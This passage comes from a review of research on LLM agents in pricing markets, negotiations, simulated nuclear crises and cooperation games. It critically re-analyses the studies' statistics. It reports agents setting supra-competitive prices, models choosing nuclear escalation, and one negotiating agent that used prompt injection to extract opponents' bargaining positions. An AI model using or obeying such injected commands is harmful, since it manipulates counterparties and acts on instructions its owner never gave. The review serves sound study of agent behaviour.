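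The main experiments by Keppo and colleagues change the situation instead. They use a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with ten runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 1.80, or 22% above the competitive price, while two short-sighted agents charged 1.47. The incentives justify a difference in this direction. A mixed pair charged 1.62. When one of two patient agents couldn't see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58, which also makes sense, since an agent can't punish a price cut it doesn't see.

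Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Three patient agents charged 2.00, four charged 1.63, and with five the lowest final price averaged 1.51. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive price, and conclude that collusion fails with five sellers. But they use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 throughout, even though the competitive price falls as sellers join. Their demand formula gives about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, so the actual excess is about 46%, 23% and 15%. The five agents therefore still priced above the competitive level, although they didn't settle on a common price within 1,000 periods.

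The price of 2.00 in the three-seller result is exactly the monopoly price for that market, but it is also a round number, and agents might settle on it for that reason alone. Changing the unit cost would move the monopoly price away from 2.00 and show which of the two explains the result.

### Negotiators with human-written prompts

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 253 people from more than 50 countries write prompts, whereas researchers wrote the handful of instructions used in the pricing experiments. After practising in a test environment, each person wrote one prompt that had to work in several negotiations. Every agent using these prompts then negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in total.

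One task was the sale of a chair, in which a better price for one side was worse for the other. The other two, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a candidate, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by conceding on what mattered less to them. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.2 with the same description of each task, so consistent differences between them had to come from the prompts.

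Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how strongly each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached deals more often. In negotiations over several issues, they earned more points on average, but only because they reached more deals. When agents reached a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points from it and more dominant agents earned more.

A warm agent can earn less per deal than a cold one and still earn more overall. In a hypothetical example, if the warm agent closes 80% of its negotiations for 50 points each and the cold one closes 60% for 60 points each, they average 40 and 36 points across all negotiations. Selection could also explain part of the warm agent's lower score per deal, because an agent that closes more difficult negotiations will have more deals with little to gain, even if it bargains equally well.

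These correlations come from prompts that differ in many ways. People who asked for warmth may also have told their agents to compromise or to avoid walking away, and those instructions, rather than the tone, could explain the extra deals. Adding or removing friendly phrases in otherwise identical prompts would test the effect of tone alone. Because the competition used only one model, it also can't show whether some models negotiate more warmly than others under the same prompt.

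Some prompts exploited the fact that the opponent was an LLM. The agent that claimed the most value for itself used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages so that the other model would treat them as instructions. It got opponents to reveal their bargaining positions and then pressed them for better terms. Opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The overall winner reasoned through its goals, limits and likely concessions before negotiating, and its prompt included protections against revealing this analysis. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value claimed, value created and opponents' ratings.

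A command injected by an opponent is part of the situation, but it affects a negotiating agent as if it were in the agent's own prompt. The agent's behaviour can therefore depend on wording that its owner never wrote or saw.

### Agents in actual use

Companies already use such systems to set prices and negotiate. Fish and colleagues cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, and Keppo and colleagues mention a small real shop where Anthropic let Claude set prices. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using an automated platform from the company Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts. The person who wrote the prompt-injection agent said they worked for a company that sells AI negotiation to large corporations.

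These examples show that firms delegate such decisions, but not how wording affects them. Keppo and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that LLM pricing was too recent to have produced public data at scale. They cite field evidence on other pricing software from Assad and colleagues (2024), who found that algorithmic pricing raised German petrol stations' margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. This finding supports the general concern about high prices, but the study doesn't test prompts. To measure the effect of prompts in a real market, a researcher would need a firm's prompts, the dates it changed them, and the prices before and after each change. Ideally, the firm would randomize the changes across products or shops.

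## Simulated military crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing states in an invented nuclear crisis, with a deadline in some games but not others. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other two models and won most of the games with one. This is detailed evidence on how a deadline can affect a model's strategic choices, although the deadline wasn't the only difference between the two groups of games.

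### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The two states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960, with more warheads on one side and a larger army on the other. On every turn, a model assesses the crisis and forecasts its rival's next move. It then announces what it intends to do (the signal) and separately chooses what it will actually do. Both sides choose at the same time and see each other's signals and actions only afterwards.

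The actions form a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each a number, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Eight concessions run from −5 (a symbolic gesture) to −95 (complete surrender), and the option at 0 returns a state's forces to their starting positions. Conventional options go up to 100. Higher options include nuclear signalling (125), a tactical nuclear strike on a military target (450), a threat against major cities (850) and strategic nuclear war (1000). The state that picks the higher option gains territory, and a lead of 5 points wins outright.

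No model ever chose one of the eight concessions. Payne finds this somewhat alarming, but his rules give players little reason to concede, because the less forceful side loses territory and territory determines the winner.

The rules also add escalation that no model chose. When a model picks an option at 125 or above, the software replaces it 5–15% of the time with an option one to three rungs higher, never lower. These accidents caused two of the three strategic nuclear wars, the main complaint in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950 in those two games. Only Gemini chose 1000 deliberately.

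At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of games, but by the LessWrong post's count, no model chose to do so more than 11% of the time. Both figures can be right because an average game contains about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one.

### Games with and without a deadline

Nine games had only a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the prompt announced a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and the state with more territory at that point won. The win counts below leave out games between copies:

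| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, deadline | Mean action, open-ended | Mean action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

GPT-5.2 changed the most. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in deadline games, and the share of games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons rose from 17% to 100%. Accidents don't explain this change. The two that ended in strategic war added only about 4 points to its mean action, though each also ended a game in its favour.

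Claude and Gemini used about the same average level of force with and without a deadline. Claude won fewer deadline games mainly because GPT-5.2 played differently, going from 0–3 against Claude without a deadline to 3–0 with one. Against Gemini, Claude still won two of its three deadline games. GPT-5.2 and Claude played only six games, however. If the deadline made no difference and each model won three of the six, a split this clean would still occur one time in ten, so GPT-5.2's actions are better evidence of the deadline's effect than its wins.

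The phrase "deadline effect" comes from *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a King's College London news release. In Payne's study, the deadline came with particular scenarios instead of being added to an otherwise unchanged one, and he acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the two. In one scenario, each side reads that whoever strikes first will probably survive and that success requires decisive nuclear action. In another, defeat means the end of the nation's independence, and the prompt includes the line "all options must be considered". A model that chooses nuclear action in these scenarios may be responding to the story, since changing the story can reverse a model's choices even when the payoffs stay the same.

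GPT-5.2 chose 950 in the first-strike scenario on turn 5 of 15, well before the deadline, so the story seems a more likely cause of the escalation than the deadline. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early. The best evidence for an effect of the deadline itself comes from a contest over mineral deposits, in which neither state faces destruction and the one with more territory after turn 15 takes everything. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on turn 15, wrote that there was no future turn to recover, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

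Payne also says that in earlier rounds without an enforced deadline, GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario, even though the prompt said its survival depended on striking. This suggests that the deadline influenced the model's choices more than the story did. The comparison comes close to isolating the deadline's effect, but Payne gives no figures for it.

### What a last turn justifies

A known last turn can change the best action for a player whose aims stay the same. Suppose a player values a win at 1 and a loss at 0, and counts the use of nuclear weapons as a cost *h*. Escalating now wins with probability *p*. Holding back wins with probability *v*, because there may be time to recover by other means. The player should escalate if

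p − h > v

If *p* = 0.6, *h* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5, escalating is worth 0.3 and holding back is worth 0.5, so the player holds back. If the same player is behind on the last turn, there is no time to recover, so *v* falls to about 0 and the player escalates. The rival also has no later turn in which to retaliate.

GPT-5.2's restraint and its late strikes could therefore come from a single disposition. Payne similarly suggests that training on human ratings gave the model a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute ban, but he can't test this because he has no access to OpenAI's training details.

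The calculation leaves part of the shift unexplained, because the open-ended games also had a last turn, set by a 40-turn limit that the models could take into account. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns, neither went above 125, although one was slightly behind with no turns left to catch up. Claude did react to the limit in another open-ended game, signalling 175 but choosing 850 on turn 40. GPT-5.2 seems to have responded more to a prompt that stressed the deadline and what defeat would mean than to the existence of a last turn. This doesn't prove bias, because a player with less at stake could reasonably decide that a win isn't worth a nuclear strike.

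In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 also kept holding back as its chances worsened. Payne reports that restraint never improved its position when it was losing. A player trying to win should have lowered its estimate of *v* long before turn 40.

A deadline should also make the leading player wary, since a rival with nothing to lose may take a desperate risk. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude led by 3.98 points and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. It predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities and won by knockout. If Claude's forecast ignored the deadline, it is a clearer case of environment-induced bias than GPT-5.2's escalation. Claude had some grounds for the forecast, though, because GPT-5.2 had often signalled stronger action than it took.

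### Prompts that lower escalation, and one that raised it

Concern about escalation goes back to a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues had each of five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, play all eight nations in a 14-day simulation. All five models escalated at the start, though *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the violent and nuclear actions as rare outliers among mostly peaceful ones. The models are now several generations old, but other researchers have reused the study's design.

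Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, took the version with a neutral starting situation and tried to reduce escalation with short additions to a prompt of about 1,800 words. They used only Mistral-7B, a small open model, with ten runs per condition. Each action has a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. These are the average scores per nation:

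| Condition | Average score | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Added summary of research on escalation | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Asked to balance objectives and risks | 4.61 | −28% |
| Asked to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | −57% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Original prompt, temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |

With the de-escalation prompt, nuclear actions fell from 0.08 per nation per game to none. The earlier rate amounts to about six actions across all ten games, and these may have come from only one or two games.

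The more plainly an addition to the prompt asked for restraint, the more it reduced escalation. The research summary, which mostly gives the model facts, had very little effect. Mistral was probably following instructions, so the experiment shows that a user can steer the model but not that wording biased its original play. More surprisingly, lowering the temperature cut the escalation score by almost half without any change to the prompt. This suggests that much of the escalation came from less probable actions that random sampling sometimes picked.

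Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. They consider Mistral a hard test because it has little safety training and should escalate readily. But a model that escalates readily also has more room to improve, and the researchers didn't measure whether the nations still achieved their objectives. They acknowledge that the result needs replication on other models.

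Prompts can increase escalation as well as reduce it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe a wargame in which AI players found ways out of a border crisis, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the model's disposition, but they ran each of their three set-ups only a few times and don't claim to have shown this. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, and that difference could matter as much as the goal.

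*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested added sentences on a much larger scale, with eight models and 76 escalation scenarios. One sentence said that the situation endangered the state's survival, and the next mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. With both sentences added, three of the eight models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often. A threat to survival changes the stakes, so some increase may be reasonable. Mentioning a strike shouldn't matter, because nuclear use was already on the list of answers. The two sentences always appeared together, so it is impossible to tell which one had the effect.

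Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

### Do extreme scenarios force extreme choices?

Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) objects that the regimes in Payne's study often face a first strike or annihilation, so the findings can't be extrapolated to the real world. The article adds that the developers' top models might have played differently. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that such games provide data about language models, not about how people would behave in a crisis. They expect models to escalate because the available writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down.

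In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) accepts that the scenarios are artificial and that nobody proposes to let LLMs make nuclear decisions. Payne argues, however, that deception, reputation management and risk-taking that varies with context matter wherever the stakes are high, particularly as models start to advise human strategists.

This is a good reason to study the models' behaviour, but it doesn't make the 95% figure a forecast. The comparison between open-ended and deadline games also remains confounded, because all the scenarios that threaten a state with destruction are in the deadline group.

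Payne also disputes that the Cold War setting primed the models to act like Cold War leaders, pointing out that each model played both sides and that the three behaved very differently with the same background. The background therefore didn't determine how they played, but it could still have made all three more aggressive than another setting would have.

### Long games and short questions

A long game can reveal patterns that a single question can't, because an opponent needs many turns to learn to trust a player's signals before the player can exploit that trust. Claude matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of force, but went beyond them in 60–70% of its actions at higher levels. Payne's records make the models look somewhat more deceptive than they were. In at least one published example, he lists GPT-5.2's action as the accidental 1000 instead of the 725 it chose.

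A drawback of Payne's games is the small sample. The 329 turns aren't independent observations, because an early strike affects everything that follows. Jensen and colleagues instead collected about 380,000 short answers, which let them estimate how often each model chooses a nuclear option and how consistent it is. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time. They shuffled the options on every run, so part of the disagreement could come from the order. Still, if single answers vary this much, a replay of one of Payne's games could easily end differently.

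When a model answers short questions, it has no opponent who remembers its earlier choices, and its answers have no later consequences. Repeating the questions doesn't fix this. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures its behaviour precisely but doesn't reveal a bias that every run shares.

The two approaches can be combined. A researcher could stop a long game just before the deadline, keep its history, and ask the model for its next action hundreds of times, with and without telling it that this turn is the last. Fish and colleagues did something similar when they returned their simulated markets to an earlier period and replaced the agents' plans. In Payne's mineral contest, this would show whether GPT-5.2 struck because of the deadline or because of the preceding fourteen turns.

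## Comparisons across models: stable disposition or phrasing?

Payne's three models played the same nuclear crises very differently, and nearly every other experiment has also found large differences between models. A difference under one prompt doesn't establish a stable disposition, because the models may simply react differently to that prompt. If the difference comes from stable dispositions, the more cooperative of two models should stay more cooperative when the prompt is reworded, even if both models' cooperation rates change. The difference should also recur in other games that set a player's own interest against the joint interest, and help predict what the models do in tasks that don't look like games.

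Only a comparison across rewordings can show whether differences in choices come from the models or from the phrasing. If a researcher writes every game in the same style, the models could rank the same way in all of them, and that ranking might still depend on the style.

### Splitting the variation between model and prompt

Suppose two models play the same game under two prompts and cooperate at these invented rates:

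| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| **Model B** | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| **Average** | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The squared distances of the four rates from the overall average of 50% are 900, 100, 100 and 900, which average 500. Each model's average is 20 points from 50%, so differences between the models account for 400 (20²) of the 500, or 80% of the variation. Each prompt's average is 10 points from 50%, so differences between the prompts account for the remaining 100 (10²), or 20%. Model A's cooperation rate is 40 points higher than the other model's under either prompt.

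Now suppose that A cooperates 90% of the time under the first prompt and 10% under the second, while B does the opposite (these rates are invented too). Both models and both prompts average 50%, so all the variation lies in the interaction, meaning that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. An experimenter who used only the first prompt would call A cooperative and B selfish, and one who used only the second would conclude the reverse. An experimenter who tested both but published only the averages would report that wording makes no difference.

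The shares also depend on which models and prompts the experimenter picks. If B in the first example is replaced by a model that cooperates 75% of the time under one prompt and 55% under the other, the prompt still changes each model's rate by 20 points, but the share due to the model falls from 80% to 6%. So any figure for how much phrasing matters applies to a particular set of models and prompts.

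### Twenty-five models and one template per game

Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games, collecting 826,990 decisions. Cooperation rates differed widely between models. These rates are averages over ten games, including four versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and three public goods games. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85.

Affonso concludes that models have "strategic personalities" shaped by their training. But the wording never varied. Each game has one template, in which only the labels and the order of the options change. Affonso had planned to add cover stories, stated goals and personality prompts, but did not run them at scale. The study therefore can't show whether the ranking of the models survives rewording, though it has a good deal to say about how they behave under this one template. These are cooperation rates for six of the models:

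| Model | All rounds | First round | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 100% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 100% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 86.9% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 89.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
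| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A first-round choice can't be a reaction to the opponent's play, so the gap between 100% and 2.4% is the study's best evidence that the models differ. The other columns describe a model better than its overall average does. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, have almost the same average (69.0% and 70.9%), but in the last round Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 59%. Affonso suggests that cooperation is a goal in itself for the models that keep cooperating to the end, but acknowledges that they may instead fail to infer that nobody can retaliate after the last round.

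The averages are harder to compare because the opponents differed. The nine most expensive models played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while the 16 cheaper ones also played against each other. Affonso sees the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 (39.8%) and Claude Opus 4.6 as a sign that Anthropic's training makes its more capable models more cooperative. But after the first round, Opus made 72% of its choices just after the opponent had cooperated, and Haiku only 50%. Both models cooperate mainly after the opponent has cooperated. With the same mix of opponents' moves as Opus, Haiku would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds instead of 37%, which removes nearly half of the gap. This correction is somewhat too large, since a player who cooperates more also gets more cooperation back from tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano's low cooperation is harder to attribute to its opponents,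 because it hardly cooperated even after they had.

Affonso also names the developer as the main predictor of cooperation. In the 25 published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variation between models, but sorting the models at random into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average.

Any disposition seems to belong to a version of a model and not to a company. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small "Mini" models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (2.5) and then 56.8% (3). A firm upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the defection rate rise from about 50% to 94%. This is a large increase, but not the 33-fold one that Affonso warns of. The figure of 33 is the ratio between the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano.

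A model's cooperation rate is a rough guide to how much it trusts other players, but a poor guide to how hard it bargains. In a trust game, one player sends tokens that triple on the way, and the other decides how many to return. On Affonso's trust index, which runs from 0 to 1, GPT-5 Nano scored 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.66. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59, even though it cooperated only 19.9% of the time. Cooperative models didn't generally demand smaller shares when bargaining.

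### From games to scientific reports

In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) tested whether a model's play in games predicts its performance on other work. They had 41 open models with up to 70 billion parameters play six games. They then had teams of agents, each team running on a single model, analyse a dataset and write a scientific report on a shared budget. GPT-5.4 mini scored the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness, each from 0 to 1.

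Kumar and colleagues fitted a regression that predicts these scores from the games while controlling for the models' size and benchmark results. The table gives the predicted change in each score when the behaviour in a game increases by one standard deviation:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort, when the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
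| Contribution to the group's pool in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Contribution towards a target that averts a loss | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Extraction from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Extraction when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Withdrawal from a pool that both teams need | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The signs of the coefficients are less consistent than they would be if a general cooperative disposition made models better teammates. Models that gave more in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, while models that put more effort into the first game wrote more accurate but less complete ones. The two large coefficients for extraction are probably an artefact, because both come from nearly the same decision. When two predictors move together, a regression can give one a large positive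 weight and the other a large negative weight without either meaning much alone.

Only withdrawal has the same sign in all three columns, and it is a doubtful measure of cooperation because taking less is not always the cooperative choice. In that game, each player takes between 0 and 10 units from the pool to do their part of the team's work. The team succeeds if all ten players take 6, but if all take 5, production falls short and nobody gets the reward.

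The published intervals around these coefficients are also too narrow. The regression treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as independent once it has accounted for the predictors, but each model has only one profile, so the coefficients for eleven model characteristics rest on just 41 profiles. A model's behavior in the games may well help predict how it will work in a team, but this analysis doesn't establish how much.

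A model's consistent habit can also be mistaken for a disposition. Some of the smallest models chose nearly the maximum in several games, with efforts of 9.9 to 10 and extractions of 9.5 to 10. Their efforts looked cooperative and their extractions greedy, but the models may just have been picking large numbers.

Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing two versions of their prompts. They placed each model's play on a scale from 0 (the best joint outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium) and found a difference of only 0.007 between the versions. They describe a trivial change, "Now make your decision" against "Please make your decision now", but the prompts in their appendix differ more than that. The second version rewrites the rules as flowing prose, and the two public goods prompts, as printed, give different sizes for the group that shares the pool, eight members in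 one and five in the other.

The figure of 0.007 is an average over 41 models, and the regression has no term for the interaction between model and prompt. The second invented example, in which rates of 90% and 10% swap places, would have produced an average effect of zero. The result is good evidence that this rewriting doesn't push models in general towards selfish play, but individual models may have moved a long way in opposite directions.

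### Free-riding by reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) claim in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that a whole class of models, those trained to reason at length before answering, is disposed to cooperate less. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. Every copy received 20 tokens per round and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. The software multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the result equally among that group's members. The prompt set no goal, so a model that chose selfishly wasn't following an instruction to do so.

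The researchers counted a player as a free-rider in any round in which it gave 5 tokens or fewer. OpenAI's o1-mini did so 69.3% of the time and o1-preview 51.4%. The four models without reasoning training (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B) never did. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, had rates of 7.2%, 0% and 29.5% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings, so the pattern is less general than the paper's title suggests. The figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting each come from a single run. All these models are several generations old.

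The o1 models also differ from the others in ways besides reasoning, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Tests of the same model with and without reasoning find much smaller differences. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, reasoning variants were not clearly further from the joint optimum (a difference of 0.021, with an interval from −0.067 to +0.110). Affonso measured 39.8% cooperation for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning and 39.3% with it. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. Something particular to how OpenAI trained the o1 models therefore seems a better explanation than reasoning itself.

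Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also reworded the game for two models, presenting it as a community project in which members invest. Llama 3.3 70B still never free-rode, while o1-mini's free-riding rate fell from 69.3% to 45.7%. The models kept their order, but the gap between them narrowed by almost 24 points. They ran the new version only once per model, and the two models started at opposite extremes, so a reversal would have been surprising. Six changes to the game's numbers, such as a larger endowment or costlier punishment, didn't reverse the order either.

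### Varying the model and the framing together

Teo's working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) comes closer to separating variation due to the model from variation due to the prompt. It tests a single model family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, in a four-player, ten-round public goods game. It covers all 360 combinations of six model sizes, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision, three framings (neutral, cooperative and competitive), and versions with and without instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

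Instruction tuning had by far the largest average effect on the first contribution, while the framing had no significant average effect. Because the design is balanced, we can roughly estimate each factor's share of the variance in first contributions from the published coefficients. Instruction tuning accounts for about half and the framing for less than 1%.

The effect of framing depended on model size. Competitive framing made small models contribute more and large models less, a real but milder version of the pattern in the second invented example. This interaction accounts for roughly 5% of the variation, several times as much as the average effect of framing. Teo suggests that only the larger models understood what the framing implied, which is plausible. If so, the small models' insensitivity to wording would reflect a failure of comprehension rather than a stable disposition. The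 effect of instruction tuning is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because a model without it only continues the text and may not be playing the game.

Teo's study also includes a guessing game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. In level-k theory, a level-0 player guesses 50, a level-1 player assumes the others guess 50 and picks 33.3, a level-2 player assumes they guess 33.3 and picks 22.2, and so on. Teo's main claim is about a different kind of stability, in which a model retrieves a level that training has tied to the type of game and keeps to it without working through the specific game.

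Results from the public goods game give some support for this. People start by contributing about half of their tokens and then give 0.91 fewer each round, whereas the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model, with 32 billion parameters, gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, but it didn't stop contributing in an announced last round, except at one temperature. It seems to have responded to whether the game had a fixed end but not to which round it was in. This doesn't hold for all newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro dropped to zero in Affonso's last rounds.

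The levels themselves look less stable. The model with 3 billion parameters guessed about 0.9 when the software stored its parameters with four bits each, and 44.5 with eight bits. These guesses correspond to roughly level 10 and level 0, although the model and prompt were the same. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature. This is less than one step down from 50 but exactly two steps down from 100, so its level depends on the assumed starting point.

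### How much belongs to the model?

The arithmetic of the invented examples also works on published rates. The table below applies it to the free-riding rates from the community-project rewording and to Prisoner's Dilemma results from two of the experiments on stories:

| Change of prompt | Number of models | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rules or community project (Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues) | 2 | 92% | 4% | 4% |
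| Story or bare payoffs (Cobben and colleagues) | 9 | 28% | 51% | 20% |
| Business meeting or friends (Lorè and Heydari) | 3 | 10% | 73% | 17% |

The model's share runs from 10% to 92%, mostly because some comparisons use two opposite models, which makes the model's share large, and others use two opposite stories, which makes the prompt's share large. Changing the story also changes more than the phrasing, since a friend or a patient at risk can give a player a reason to cooperate. In both story comparisons, the interaction between model and prompt is too large to ignore. In the payoff-scaling experiment of Huynh and colleagues, the effect of the prompt's language also depended mostly on which model received it.

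One argument that training gives models stable dispositions is that Affonso used the same wording for every model. The gap between 100% and 2.4% in the first round, and the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, must therefore partly reflect differences between the models. Teo identifies one such difference, instruction tuning, by comparing versions of the same family with and without it. On this view, a change of wording mostly raises or lowers every model's rate, as in the first invented example, and a firm choosing between two models can still rely on their ranking.

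A difference between models under one prompt may only reflect how each model interprets that prompt. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated more than GPT-4o in Cobben and colleagues' stories but less when given only the payoffs. Writing a persona as bullets instead of prose changed cooperation by 1 to 77 points, depending on the model, which is a wide enough range to reorder a ranking. Testing more games doesn't help if all the prompts share one style. Some prompts also have similar effects across models. For example, the same pricing instruction led to higher prices with both GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3.1.

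The evidence rules out phrasing as the only cause of the differences between models, but a cooperation rate from one template is a poor measure of a model's disposition. A disposition might be better described as a rule for responding to situations. Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in the first round of all of Affonso's ten-round games and in nearly all of the one-shot stories, but never in the one-shot games with bare payoffs. These results would fit a rule of cooperating when it could expect something in return or when outsiders might suffer, and otherwise maximising its points. However, a model following that rule would defect in the last of ten rounds, and Opus 4.5 still cooperated there 56% of the time.

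A researcher would have to state such a rule before running the test, because one is easy to invent afterwards. The test would need new situations, including some in which the rule predicts cooperation and others in which it predicts defection. The researcher would present each situation in several independent wordings and give every model the same set. If the rule describes a disposition, the model's choices should change with the situation as the rule predicts and stay much the same across the wordings.
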